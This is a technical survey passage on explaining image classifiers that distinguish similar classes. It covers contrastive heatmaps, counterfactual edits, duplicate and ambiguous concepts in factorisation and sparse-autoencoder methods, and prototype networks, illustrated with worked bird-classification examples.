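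The share of the heat inside a box around the bird also rose on CUB, from 0.58 to 0.63 with Grad-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, cites these localisation results and recommends that explanations of fine-grained classes ask "why this class rather than the closest alternative?" more often. However, the box surrounds the whole bird, so a map scores higher for avoiding the background, regardless of which part of the bird it highlights.

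The default *γ* of 0.6 leaves much of the shared evidence in place. In the eagle example, it gives feathers 3 × (2 − 0.6 × 2) = 2.4, the white head 0.92 and the beak 0.76, so feathers would still come first. They fall behind the white head only when *γ* exceeds about 0.84. In the tests by Zhang, Gu and colleagues, the relative drop was greatest at 0.8 and slightly smaller at higher values.

### Editing an image until the class changes

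An older approach looks for a change to the image that would make the network predict the other class. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) took a bird photograph and a second photograph that the network assigned to a chosen rival species. They tried replacing the activations at each position in the first with those from each position in the second, and kept the swap that most increased the rival's probability. A 7 by 7 grid gives 2,401 candidates for the first swap. They repeated this step until the prediction changed. For a crested auklet compared with a red-faced cormorant, the explanation marked the beak in both photographs.

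These swaps could connect unrelated parts. *SCOUT* (2020) reports that Goyal and colleagues' method sometimes highlighted irrelevant areas such as the background, and presents a method that marked matching parts instead. To distinguish a Laysan albatross from a sooty albatross, it highlighted the throat and bill, which are white and yellow in the Laysan and black in the sooty. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) required each swap to exchange the same body part and used several photographs of the other class. They report that the swapped parts agreed 27% better than with a competing method, and that their method ran about ten times faster.

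Such explanations show where two birds differ but leave the reader to work out whether the difference is in colour, shape or texture. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using concepts that people can interpret to guide how an image is edited. The method builds the classifier into the image generator, so the edits explain that classifier rather than an existing one trained separately.

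### Choosing the rival

Explaining one class against another requires choosing the other class, and researchers do this in different ways. Goyal and colleagues let the user name it. Williamson and colleagues use the three classes that the network most often confuses with the predicted one on validation images. Another option is the class with the network's second-highest score for the image being explained. When the network is wrong, the correct class is usually the most useful comparison, but choosing it requires knowing the correct label.

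The choice of comparison class can change which part of the image the explanation marks. Zhang, Gu and colleagues compared an Andean siskin with three similar birds. The ordinary heatmap marked its yellow neck and chest, but the other birds have yellow parts too. Against the Patagonian sierra finch, the heatmap moved to the wing, against the canary to the head, and against the bananaquit to the back. A reader who sees only one of these maps may assume the marked part is why the network recognised a siskin. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank at all, but not why he chose water over tea.

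The measured benefit also depended on which rival class was used. Comparing with the network's second choice raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.198, but comparing with its fourth choice left it at 0.174. The measure compares the correct class with its closest rival, so an explanation that uses the same rival has an advantage.

Averaging over all other classes avoids having to choose a rival, but it largely loses the contrast with similar classes. In the eagle example, the average over macaw, vulture and fire engine gives feathers 2.0, the white head 0.93 and the beak 0.53. One unrelated class, the fire engine, is enough to put feathers first again, and most ImageNet classes are unrelated to eagles. Weighting each rival by its probability works better. The white head then gets 1.0, the beak 0.21 and feathers almost nothing, because the fire engine has a negligible probability.

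Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested this weighting, which Wang and Wang proposed in 2022, on a network trained on CUB. Heatmaps that subtracted an average over all classes looked almost the same as ordinary ones, but the weighted version found regions that mattered more to the decision. In photographs where the network gave its second choice a probability above 10%, that species had on average 29% of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked in the second species' favour raised this share to 46%. Keeping the regions marked by the weighted contrast instead raised it to 76%, enough to reverse the decision.

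### When the classes differ in many small ways

One feature accounts for more than half of the gap between the eagle and the macaw, but other pairs may have no such feature. For two sparrow species, for example, 40 of 65 concepts might favour the first species by 0.1 each, and the other 25 might favour the second by 0.1 each. The gap is then 1.5, and a list of the top three concepts accounts for only 0.3 of it. The list is correct, but it suggests that a few concepts are decisive when none are, and it omits all the evidence for the second species.

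Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of concepts instead of ranking single ones. They define a contrastive explanation as a set of concepts whose removal from the activations changes the prediction, when removing only part of the set would not. For some images of ships, for example, they had to remove both "bay" and "countryside". Testing single concepts would miss such joint effects. For the two sparrows, though, any 16 of the 40 concepts form such a set, which gives about 63 billion equally good explanations.

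Canizales and colleagues count a change to any other class, rather than to a named rival. To keep the search feasible, they assume that restoring an erased concept never switches the prediction away from the original class. They support this with experiments on classes such as ship and deer. The assumption is riskier for similar classes, because some concepts in an image favour the rival, as one of the beagle concepts favoured the foxhound. Restoring such a concept when the gap between the classes is narrow could change the prediction.

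The explanation lengths that Kaidashova and colleagues report suggest that similar classes often differ in many small ways at the level of single units. Even their strongest band needed about 17 concepts to separate a teapot from a similar vase. A method that groups units into broader concepts would give a shorter list, but it might merge features that the network distinguishes.

### What a contrast hides

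Subtraction removes whatever two classes share, even if the classifier responds mainly to it. Feathers contribute 77% of the eagle logit but disappear from the contrast with the macaw. A reader who sees only "white head, hooked beak" could conclude that the network would classify any object with those two features as an eagle.

Williamson and colleagues found a slight sign of this in VGG-19. Their method, CASE, removes from the explanation of one class the direction it shares with the three classes the network confuses with it. Masking the pixels that CASE selected lowered the network's confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM, which does not compare classes. They explain that the regions that distinguish two classes are not always the ones that most affect confidence. In the other three networks, CASE did about as well as the ordinary heatmaps or better.

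The omission is more serious when the shared evidence is something the network should not rely on. In one CUB photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted the beach behind the bird. Finer-CAM suppresses such a background if the compared classes have a similar one, which Zhang, Gu and colleagues consider an advantage because it removes noise. But if a network recognises two species of gull partly by the beach, the beach raises both logits and disappears from the difference between them. Someone checking whether the network relies on backgrounds would then miss the beach, unless they compared a gull with an inland bird.

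Visser and colleagues avoid this omission by showing each concept's effect on both logits next to its effect on the gap between them. For the beagle and the foxhound, several important concepts had large effects on both logits that partly cancelled. In the comparison with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, more concepts raised the beagle logit while barely raising the ridgeback logit.

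## Why one feature appears as several concepts

A contrastive ranking works best when each feature appears only once. Concept extraction methods don't guarantee this, because they group or reconstruct activations, and several similar concept vectors can often do that as well as one, or slightly better.

For example, ACE listed wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that all three had similarly high TCAV scores. TCAV scores each concept on its own, so duplicates don't lower one another's scores, and a single feature can take several of the top places in a ranking. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether to combine the three into one "ocean" concept.

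### Clusters that share a direction

ACE's settings make it likely that one feature will appear as several concepts. ACE creates 25 clusters per class, so a feature that fills 30% of the segments, as the sea might, has enough segments for seven clusters of average size. K-means reduces the total squared distance between segments and their cluster centres, and splitting a large, varied group often reduces it more than giving a small, rare feature its own cluster. ACE's filters remove small and rare clusters but don't compare clusters with each other, so a common feature passes them easily even when it fills several clusters.

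Cutting the photographs into segments of three sizes could also produce duplicates, but it doesn't always. For example, ACE grouped two car windows into the same concept even though one was twice as big as the other.

One feature may also appear as several concepts because it activates the network more strongly in some cases than in others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram that has "mouth" on one axis and "eyes" on the other. One cluster of points is near the origin and another is far from it in about the same direction. Both contain the same mixture of features, weakly in the first and strongly in the second. K-means returns them as two concepts because it groups points by distance.

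For example, suppose three regions have mouth and eye activations of (1, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 0). The first two point in the same direction but are 5.7 apart. The first and third differ in direction by 45 degrees but are only 1 apart, so k-means is more likely to group those two. Similarly, it might separate faint plumage from vivid plumage. Zhang and colleagues offer the diagram as a possible explanation for their results and did not measure how often such splits occur. It is unknown whether this effect divided the ocean segments.

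Non-negative factorisation, which ICE uses, doesn't require this split. Its scores are continuous, so one vector can cover both regions, for example with a score of 1 for the weak region and 5 for the strong one. It can still produce duplicates if the user asks for too many concepts.

### Choosing the number of concepts

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats the main extraction methods as versions of the factorisation that ICE performs, each with its own constraint. K-means allows each region only one concept, and a sparse autoencoder limits how many can be active at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires all the vectors to be at right angles to each other. Only PCA's constraint rules out two vectors with the same direction. But Zhang and colleagues found that people had more trouble recognising PCA's concepts, partly because its vectors can point in directions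 that no feature occupies.

Without such a constraint, spare vectors can become duplicates. Suppose the activations for a class contained only one direction, feathers, at various strengths. One concept vector would rebuild them perfectly, but if the user asked for two, the factorisation could return the feather vector twice and divide the score between the copies in any proportion, still with no error. Real activations vary more, so the second vector would probably follow some small variation, such as the difference between sharp and blurred feathers. This would reduce the error a little, but a person would see two rows of feathers.

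Users can't rely on the reconstruction error to decide when to stop adding concepts, because an extra vector never raises the lowest possible error. The new vector can always be a copy of an old one. Zhang and colleagues tested 5 to 50 concepts per class, in steps of five, and found that fidelity, the match between the rebuilt predictions and the classifier's own, improved as the number rose. They suggest that fidelity could be used to set the number automatically, but this would favour long lists, which leave more room for duplicates. For their experiments with people, they extracted ten concepts per class and showed only the five with the highest weights.

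Non-negative factorisation computes a new set of concept vectors whenever the number of concepts changes. A feature that appears as one concept in a list of ten may therefore appear as two in a list of fifteen, and other concepts may change as well. This means a user cannot extract 30 concepts and keep the first ten, as they could with PCA, which adds vectors one at a time.

Two runs with the same number of concepts can also give different results, because the software starts with a guess for the scores and vectors and improves it in small steps, and the result can depend on that guess. Some programs calculate the starting guess from the data, so their runs give the same result, but other good results may still exist.

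Different factorisations can fit the same activations equally well. Suppose the mouth and eye activations in every region of the photographs lie between (2, 1) and (1, 2), because the two features always appear together. One factorisation uses the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which stand for "mouth" and "eyes". Another uses (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both rebuild every region exactly without negative numbers. But the vectors in the second pair are only 37 degrees apart, and each combines mouths and eyes. Their prototypes would probably all show faces, so a reader would see "face" twice instead of "mouth" and "eyes".

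### What copies do to a list

In the eagle example, feathers had a score of 3 and a weight of 2, so they contributed 6 to the logit. Suppose the method returns two copies of the feather vector and divides the score into 1.8 and 1.2:

| Concept | Score | Eagle weight | Contribution to eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| feathers, copy 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 |
| feathers, copy 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| hooked beak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
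| white head | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Logit** | | | **7.8** |

The rebuilt activations are the same as before, because 1.8 and 1.2 units of the same vector add up to 3 units. The logit is the same too, so measuring fidelity doesn't expose the copy. A list of contributions splits the contribution of 6 into 3.6 and 2.4. But for a class as a whole, ICE reports weights, and a list of weights shows the full weight of 2 twice, so a reader who adds them up would count feathers twice.

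The weights can also be misleading if the vectors differ in length. If copy 2's vector were twice as long, its score would be 0.6 and its weight 4. It would still contribute 2.4, but it would rank above copy 1 by weight even though both represent the same feature.

With two copies, feathers take the top two places in the ranking by contribution, so a list of the top three leaves out the white head. Many copies can instead push feathers down the ranking. If ten copies shared the score equally, each would contribute 0.6 and rank below the hooked beak and the white head. Feathers would still supply 6 of the 7.8 but wouldn't appear in the top two entries.

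Copies can also change a contrastive ranking. The white head accounted for 1.0 of the gap between eagle and macaw, and the hooked beak for 0.6. If the white head had two equal copies, each would account for 0.5 and the beak would rank first. Tests that remove one concept at a time also understate how much the classifier relies on a duplicated feature. For example, removing copy 1 of the feathers lowers the eagle logit by 3.6, but this doesn't measure the classifier's full reliance on feathers.

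### Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, such as the one in FaCT, learn far more concept vectors than ICE does, often more than the number of activations they reconstruct. Researchers call it *feature splitting* when several of these vectors divide up what a person would regard as one concept.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the attribute "striped belly" as an example. One learned concept might respond to stripes and another to the belly, so neither matches the whole attribute. The ocean surfaces differ because each is a complete example of ocean.

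The limit on active concepts affects which kind of split occurs. If an autoencoder can use only a few concepts per image, describing a striped belly with one specialised "striped belly" concept leaves more of them for the rest of the image than using "stripes" and "belly" separately. An autoencoder with thousands of vectors has room for many such specialised concepts. It could also learn separate vectors for wavy, calm and shiny water and use one per image.

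Klotz and colleagues tested autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 by matching learned concepts to human-annotated attributes. Their procedure picks the concept that best matches an attribute, sets aside the images it covers, and looks for another concept that covers the rest. It stops when adding a concept no longer improves the match. For the attribute "ocean", the procedure might add a concept for a different kind of ocean, but it would leave out an exact copy of a chosen concept because the copy covers no new images.

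Groups of concepts consistently matched the attributes better than single concepts did. This is partly because the procedure adds a concept to a group only if it improves the match. The procedure also counts an attribute as present when any concept in the group is active. This works for varieties of ocean, but not for the striped belly, which requires stripes and a belly at once.

A second test used pairs of synthetic images that differed in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The concepts matched to "striped" should become active in the second image, and those matched to "plain" should become inactive. Autoencoders with more concepts tended to match the annotations better but respond less correctly to these changes. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate number of concepts. In a larger set, more concepts happen to match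 an attribute, and some of them may respond to something that accompanies the attribute instead.

### Concepts that change between runs

An autoencoder may also split features differently from one training run to the next. Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders four times on the same activations from vision models, changing only the random seed. They paired the concepts from two runs to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. For one common type of autoencoder trained on DINOv2, this average was only about 0.5. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no counterpart in another, where the closest vector had a cosine of 0.58.

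As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take an average of 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts return and half are new. But the average could also be 0.5 if every concept returned considerably changed, so it doesn't show on its own how many persist.

Older methods, including two variants of non-negative factorisation, were more stable in the same tests but reconstructed the activations less accurately. ICE may therefore also show the differences between runs described above, but they are probably smaller than for sparse autoencoders. To make sparse autoencoders more stable, Fel and colleagues require each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps vectors out of directions where there are no data. This made their autoencoders about as stable as the older methods, but two vectors can still end up close together because averages of similar activations are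 themselves similar.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations, for which the correct directions are known. When the data contained 3,072 directions, all about equally common, a standard autoencoder's learned vectors had an average cosine of 0.98 with the correct ones. With 12,288 directions, this fell to 0.37, and a type of autoencoder that fixes the number of active concepts reached only 0.18, little better than random vectors. If real networks represent that many features, a list of concepts from a single run may reflect the autoencoder's training more than the classifier.

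Choi and colleagues replace the usual calculation of concept scores with a separate optimisation for each input. It balances the reconstruction error against the sum of the scores. Such a sum doesn't discourage copies, because scores of 1.8 and 1.2 cost as much as a single score of 3. They report that several vectors could indeed converge on similar directions, and they added a penalty to prevent this. For each concept active in an input, the method finds the most similar concept that is also active there. If the cosine *s* between them exceeds a limit *μ*, it adds

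(*s* − *μ*)²

to an average that training tries to reduce. Two similar vectors incur no penalty if they are never active in the same input. Two copies of "feathers" that divide the score in one photograph would move apart, whereas a vector for streaked plumage and another for plain plumage could stay close together if no photograph activated both. Across two vision and two language models, the concept vectors agreed 17.6% better between runs than the average for six other autoencoders, and the scores agreed 35.9% better.

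The changes between runs may matter less than they seem to. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which appears to study language models, found that the features that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features had little effect individually, but they reflected a small region of the activation space that did recur, and each run divided that region differently. The mouth and eyes example is similar, since both pairs of vectors describe the same plane. If ocean surfaces vary continuously between calm and wavy, the ocean region may be a stable finding even though its division into three is arbitrary.

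A single run may already indicate which concepts will recur in another. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), another study of language models, found that how closely other vectors surround a concept predicts its recurrence better than any of five other statistics. This result needs testing on image classifiers, particularly those for similar classes, where many genuine features may lie close together.

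### Overlapping words

Some methods start with a list of words instead of searching for vectors, and their duplicates come from the vocabulary. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, GRACE, for models such as CLIP that represent images and text in the same space. GRACE compares an image's vector with the vector of every word or phrase in a large vocabulary and treats the cosine as evidence that the concept is present. The vector for an image of a kitchen will be close to the vectors for "kitchen", "kitchen design" and "small kitchen".

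To reduce this overlap, GRACE has a calibration step. A small network takes the image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the method multiplies the evidence for that concept by this number. It then converts the results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to rebuild the image's vector from the text vectors. Training favours solutions with only a few large weights.

Peirone and colleagues measured the remaining overlap by sorting a vocabulary of about 15,000 phrases into 120 groups of related words and counting how many groups appeared among the 25 strongest concepts for each class. The median was 16 groups, which means that 9 of the 25 concepts came from a group already on the list. Without the calibration step, the median was 9 groups. If the groups were equally large, 25 random phrases would come from about 23 groups, but the concepts for one class should be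 more closely related than random phrases.

Entries from the same group aren't necessarily duplicates. One group includes "glass window", "glass door" and "old window", although doors and windows are different features. Another puts "staring" with "admiring". Broader groups would also make the same list look more repetitive. Comparing the counts with and without calibration is more informative than either count alone, because both use the same groups. The comparison shows that calibration spreads the list over more subjects, but it doesn't establish how many entries a person would call the same.

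### Merging similar concepts

One way to remove duplicates is to merge concepts whose vectors are similar, for example every pair whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.9. *C²R (2026)*, which presents a training method for autoencoders in language models, uses vector similarity to measure redundancy. It takes each vector's highest cosine similarity with any other vector, averages these values, and treats a high average as a sign of overlapping information.

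Merging concept vectors because their cosine similarity is high may remove the features that matter most for distinguishing similar classes. Suppose a classifier of two sparrow species has one concept vector for streaked plumage, (0.975, 0.224), and another for plain plumage, (0.975, −0.224). Their cosine similarity is 0.9. The first axis represents what all plumage has in common, and the classifier gives it the same weight for both species. On the second axis, the weight for the first species is 10 higher than the weight for the second. Each unit of streaked plumage therefore raises the first species' score by 2.24 relative to the second's, and each unit of plain plumage lowers it by the same amount. Averaging the two vectors gives (0.975, 0), which has no effect on the difference between the scores.

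A photograph with a score of 3 for streaked plumage and 0 for plain would have a gap of 6.7 in favour of the first species. Merging the two vectors would move this whole gap into the remainder, as it did with the brown and brightly coloured feathers, even though those vectors were at right angles and the streaked and plain ones are much closer together. Cosine similarity compares two vectors across all their numbers, but the choice between two similar species may depend on a small part of the vectors.

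Peirone and colleagues provide some evidence of what is lost when concepts are merged, although they studied videos of everyday activities. They compared a vocabulary of 2,139 verbs and nouns with one of 700 concepts in which related words were merged, so that "brush", "mop" and "scrub" all became "clean". When they used the concept weights to score how similar pairs of videos were, the scores' correlation with people's judgements was 0.56 for the full vocabulary and 0.51 for the merged one. Performance at finding the video that matched a description changed by less than one percentage point.

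Pruning had a similar effect. Keeping only the 343 least redundant concepts lowered the correlation from 0.56 to 0.51, and keeping 79 lowered it to 0.42. Peirone and colleagues say the vocabulary can be heavily compressed without significant loss, but these figures support that claim only for mild pruning and rough comparisons. Telling two sparrows apart presumably depends more on fine distinctions than comparing two videos does.

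Ghorbani and colleagues also tried merging clusters. One method they tested produced between 30 and 70 per class, which they combined using a second round of clustering. They preferred the results of k-means with 25 clusters, which has no merging step, but don't say whether merging was the reason.

A safer fix is to keep the vectors unchanged and group the entries only in the display. Contributions can be summed, so the two copies of feathers can appear as "feathers: 6", with 3.6 and 2.4 underneath. For the sparrows, "plumage" would show the full 6.7 in favour of the first species, because the method applies each vector's own weights before adding the contributions. A poorly chosen group makes the list less clear but doesn't change the evidence in it, as long as the reader can still open the group.

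The vectors themselves should be combined only if they have similar weights as well as similar directions, at least for the classes the reader wants to compare. The ocean surfaces can be checked in this way, because ImageNet has separate classes for seashore and lakeside. Waves might point to seashore, while calm water might fit both classes equally well. Measuring how a small step towards each surface changes the gap between the seashore and lakeside logits would show whether the classifier treats the two surfaces differently. TCAV scores alone would not be enough, because they don't measure how much the output rises.

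## Why one concept can be read in several ways

Even a list without duplicates can contain an ambiguous concept, which one reader takes for a red beak and another for a black cap. The concept vector may mix features that a person would keep apart. The prototype pictures may all show the same colour, shape and texture together. Or the network may respond to something other than what the concept's name describes. The repair depends on the cause, and may mean splitting the vector, choosing clearer pictures or correcting the name.

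*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents the method that Kaidashova and colleagues later used to measure each unit's contribution to a prediction. The paper gives four reasons why people may struggle to interpret the concepts the method finds. The concepts may be redundant, or they may be very abstract, poorly defined or mixed. The example images may vary too little, and the heatmap may not show clearly which part of the image a concept refers to. Apart from redundancy, these are problems with the vector that represents the concept or with the pictures used to show it. The list doesn't include problems with names because the method treats each unit of the network as a concept, and units have no names until people assign them.

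### Vectors that mix features

A single unit can respond to things with no obvious connection. Achtibat and colleagues found one in VGG-16 that responded both to cars and to coarse patterns such as reptile scales. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*, and no short name correctly describes what they respond to.

Factorisation can also return vectors that mix several features, particularly at late layers. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a common view of how classifiers work. The final layer has to separate the classes with a weighted sum, which is easier if all images of a class have similar activations. The activations of a class therefore become more similar from layer to layer, and its different features blend. These features may still be separate at an earlier layer.

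CRAFT uses this to split unclear concepts. It starts from images that the network assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, because the aim is to explain the network's mistakes as well. It cuts the images into crops and factorises the network's activations for them, much as ICE does. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. Each vector from this second factorisation is a sub-concept. For example, one eagle concept might have prototypes of both yellow beaks and yellow feet. At a late layer, both may simply count as evidence for eagle, while an earlier layer might represent them with different activations and so give two vectors.

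Like ICE at earlier layers, CRAFT can only estimate how much a sub-concept matters. It scales the concept scores by random amounts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output depends on each concept, including effects the concept has only in combination with others.

A concept that mixes several features is harder to split when the classes are similar. If every photograph of a species shows a red beak below a black cap, one concept vector can cover both features, and photographs of related species may not help separate them because they often show the same combination. Cropping helps somewhat, since a crop may contain the beak without the cap, but it cannot separate two properties of the same spot, such as the beak's colour and its curve.

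Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts succeeded in 70.2% of cases with the original concepts and 74.8% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Laypeople succeeded in 61.1% and 67.0% of cases, respectively, a difference that was just statistically significant.

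In the other task, participants saw a crop and two sets of images it belonged to, the original concept and the sub-concept, and chose the set that suited it better. Both groups of participants chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any narrower selection of images around a crop would probably resemble it more. Both tasks measured how coherent the pictures looked to people, not whether the network uses the sub-concepts separately.

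A separate experiment suggests that clearer concepts may not be enough when classes are similar. Participants studied a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new images. For a husky and wolf classifier, where the task was to discover a bias, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people who had seen none. For red foxes and kit foxes, they were 0.87 times as accurate, and none of the other methods improved accuracy either.

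### Letting people split a concept

CRAFT uses a second factorisation to determine where to divide a concept. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) let the user decide this instead. Their method, YoursProtoP, works on PIP-Net, a prototype network that shows each concept as the ten training patches that activate it most. They call a concept inconsistent if its patches fall into at least two groups with different visual features. For example, one concept from a bird classifier had some patches showing heads and others showing wings.

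The user labels the patches of an ambiguous concept as A, B or something else. YoursProtoP copies the part of the network that detects the concept and trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B, with everything else frozen. PIP-Net's scores at each position add up to 1 across all concepts, so if both copies start at 0.45 on a patch of a head, raising the first to 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the second. Training also uses patches of other concepts, to which neither copy should respond. The method then learns new class weights for the two concepts.

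Since a network may have hundreds of concepts, an algorithm first picks out those that may have several meanings. It compares the activations of each concept's patches, looks for groups of patches that all resemble one another, and gives the highest rank to the concepts whose groups differ most.

Michalski and colleagues tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets: CUB, car models, and breeds of cats and dogs. For each dataset, they used the ten concepts that the algorithm ranked as most inconsistent. Participants first judged whether each concept was inconsistent, then labelled its patches, and finally judged whether the two new concepts were more consistent than the old one.

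| Dataset | Judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between participants on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Car models | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

Participants saw only the worst ten of PIP-Net's bird concepts, so the figure of 91.7% means that they and the algorithm largely agreed about those ten, not that nearly all of the bird concepts are inconsistent. The improvement after splitting may be somewhat overstated, because participants were judging splits they had just requested. Michalski and colleagues suspect that some of the pet concepts mixed more than two things. YoursProtoP splits a concept only in two, although a user could repeat the process.

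They also measured purity on CUB, where a concept's purity is the share of its patches that show its most frequent body part. After ten concepts were split automatically, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But purity depends only on body parts, so a concept that mixed red heads with black heads would have perfect purity, even though that difference matters when species look alike. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so splitting every doubtful concept may make a classifier less accurate.

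YoursProtoP also changes the classifier, so that the network learns the distinction the user asked for. A sub-concept from CRAFT, by contrast, is a hypothesis about what an existing network has learned, and it can be wrong. The YoursProtoP result shows that the network can work with clearer concepts, but it doesn't explain why the original network treated heads and wings as one concept.

### Pictures that show several properties at once

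A concept can be ambiguous even if its vector responds to only one thing. A patch from a yellow wing shows a colour, the outline of the wing and the texture of feathers, and a reader can't tell from the patch which of these the network responds to. People tend to judge similarity by shape, whereas several studies have found that networks rely heavily on texture or colour. A reader may therefore first guess that the concept is a shape when it is a texture or colour.

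Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, find the relevant property by experiment. They worked with ProtoPNet, the prototype network that Chen and colleagues presented in 2019. For CUB, ProtoPNet learns ten concepts per species, or 2,000 in all. Each concept vector is identical to the network's activations for one training patch, which serves as its prototype. To check whether a new photograph contains the concept, ProtoPNet finds the position whose activations are closest to the vector and converts the squared distance *d* into a similarity:

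similarity = log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + *ε*))

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The smaller the distance, the higher the similarity.

Nauta and colleagues make five altered versions of each photograph. They shift its hue, warp it with a wave to change shapes, smooth it to remove fine texture, and reduce its contrast and its saturation. They run each version through the network and compare the same position with the concept as before. The importance of a property for that photograph is

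importance = similarity of the original − similarity of the altered version

For example, suppose shifting the hue increases *d* from 0.1 to 1. The similarity drops from 2.4 to 0.7, so hue has an importance of 1.7. If smoothing leaves *d* almost unchanged, texture matters little.

To describe a concept in general, they average these values over all the training photographs, weighting each photograph by its original similarity. The weights are necessary because an alteration has no effect where the concept is absent. If a second photograph has a similarity of only 0.1 and the alteration doesn't change it, the plain average would be about 0.85, which understates the importance of hue by about half, while the weighted average would be 1.6.

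The results contradicted some obvious readings of the prototypes. One prototype showed webbed feet, but hue was its most important property and shape mattered little. The photographs of other species that matched it best had red feet, whether webbed or not. Another seemed to show a red eye, yet it also matched birds with black eyes, because the network responded to dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked similar to a person but depended on different properties, such as shape and contrast in one case and texture in another. Nauta and colleagues used the same scores to look for redundant concepts.

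A concept's average can also hide differences between photographs. For one concept, shape was the most important property overall, but some photographs matched it mainly because of hue, texture or contrast. So even after this test, a concept may not have the same meaning in every image.

The method has limits that matter for similar classes. The alterations are mild, since strong ones could produce images unlike any in the network's training data. Hue shifts by at most a tenth of the colour circle, which turns red into orange or pink but not into green. A concept that responds to any warm colour might therefore appear not to depend on hue. The alterations also overlap, because smoothing a picture can blur its shapes slightly. Nauta and colleagues did not test whether the added scores helped people understand concepts. They also did not ask people which properties were important, because the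 scores describe the network's perception rather than a person's.

The scores also describe only how well an image matches one concept, not how the classifier chooses between two species. Measuring how much each alteration changes the difference between the two species' logits would show which property the classifier uses to tell them apart.

### A network with a separate branch for colour

A designer can build a network that keeps colour separate from the start, instead of testing for it afterwards. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) does this with two branches. One branch receives a grey version of the photograph and can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other receives a coarse colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it can't recognise shapes. LucidPPN multiplies the two branches' scores at each position. A head that scores 0.9 for a species on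 shape and texture but only 0.2 on colour gets 0.18, and the reader can see that colour caused the mismatch.

LucidPPN links each concept to a body part and uses the same parts for every class. This helps readers tell similar species apart, because they can compare the belly of one with the belly of the other. LucidPPN shows each concept as five grey patches, a bar of matching colours and five coloured patches.

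Separating colour lowered accuracy on birds but not on cars. On CUB, LucidPPN reached 81.5% and PIP-Net 84.3%; on car models, LucidPPN reached 91.6% and PIP-Net 88.2%. The grey branch alone did as well on cars as the whole network, presumably because each car model comes in many colours. Pach and colleagues also randomly rotated the hues of the CUB photographs while keeping the brightness the same. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. The grey branch stayed at 80.3% because this change is invisible in a grey picture.

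LucidPPN doesn't fully separate colour, shape and texture. Its grey branch handles shape and texture together, as Pach and colleagues acknowledge. That branch also retains brightness, so it can still detect the contrast between an eagle's white head and dark body, which most readers would call a difference in colour. LucidPPN also has to be trained as a new classifier, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

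Sixty people saw the evidence for a network's two most probable species, without the scores, and guessed which one it had chosen. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The half given LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the half given PIP-Net's, a difference that was only narrowly statistically significant. LucidPPN's display also included a drawing of a bird with the parts marked, so separating colour may not account for the whole improvement.

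### More examples, and more varied ones

A simpler remedy is to represent each concept by several image patches instead of one. Michalski and colleagues describe a 2023 network, ProtoConcepts, that does this. Pach and colleagues object that this doesn't settle which property matters, since each additional patch also has a colour, a shape and a texture.

How many ways a concept can be read depends on how much its example patches vary. Ten patches of the same red, round eye could represent the colour, the shape or the eye itself, while patches of a red eye, a red foot and a red wing share little except their colour. In VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found a unit that was most relevant for strawberries, ambulances and hens, and the examples from all three classes had red in common.

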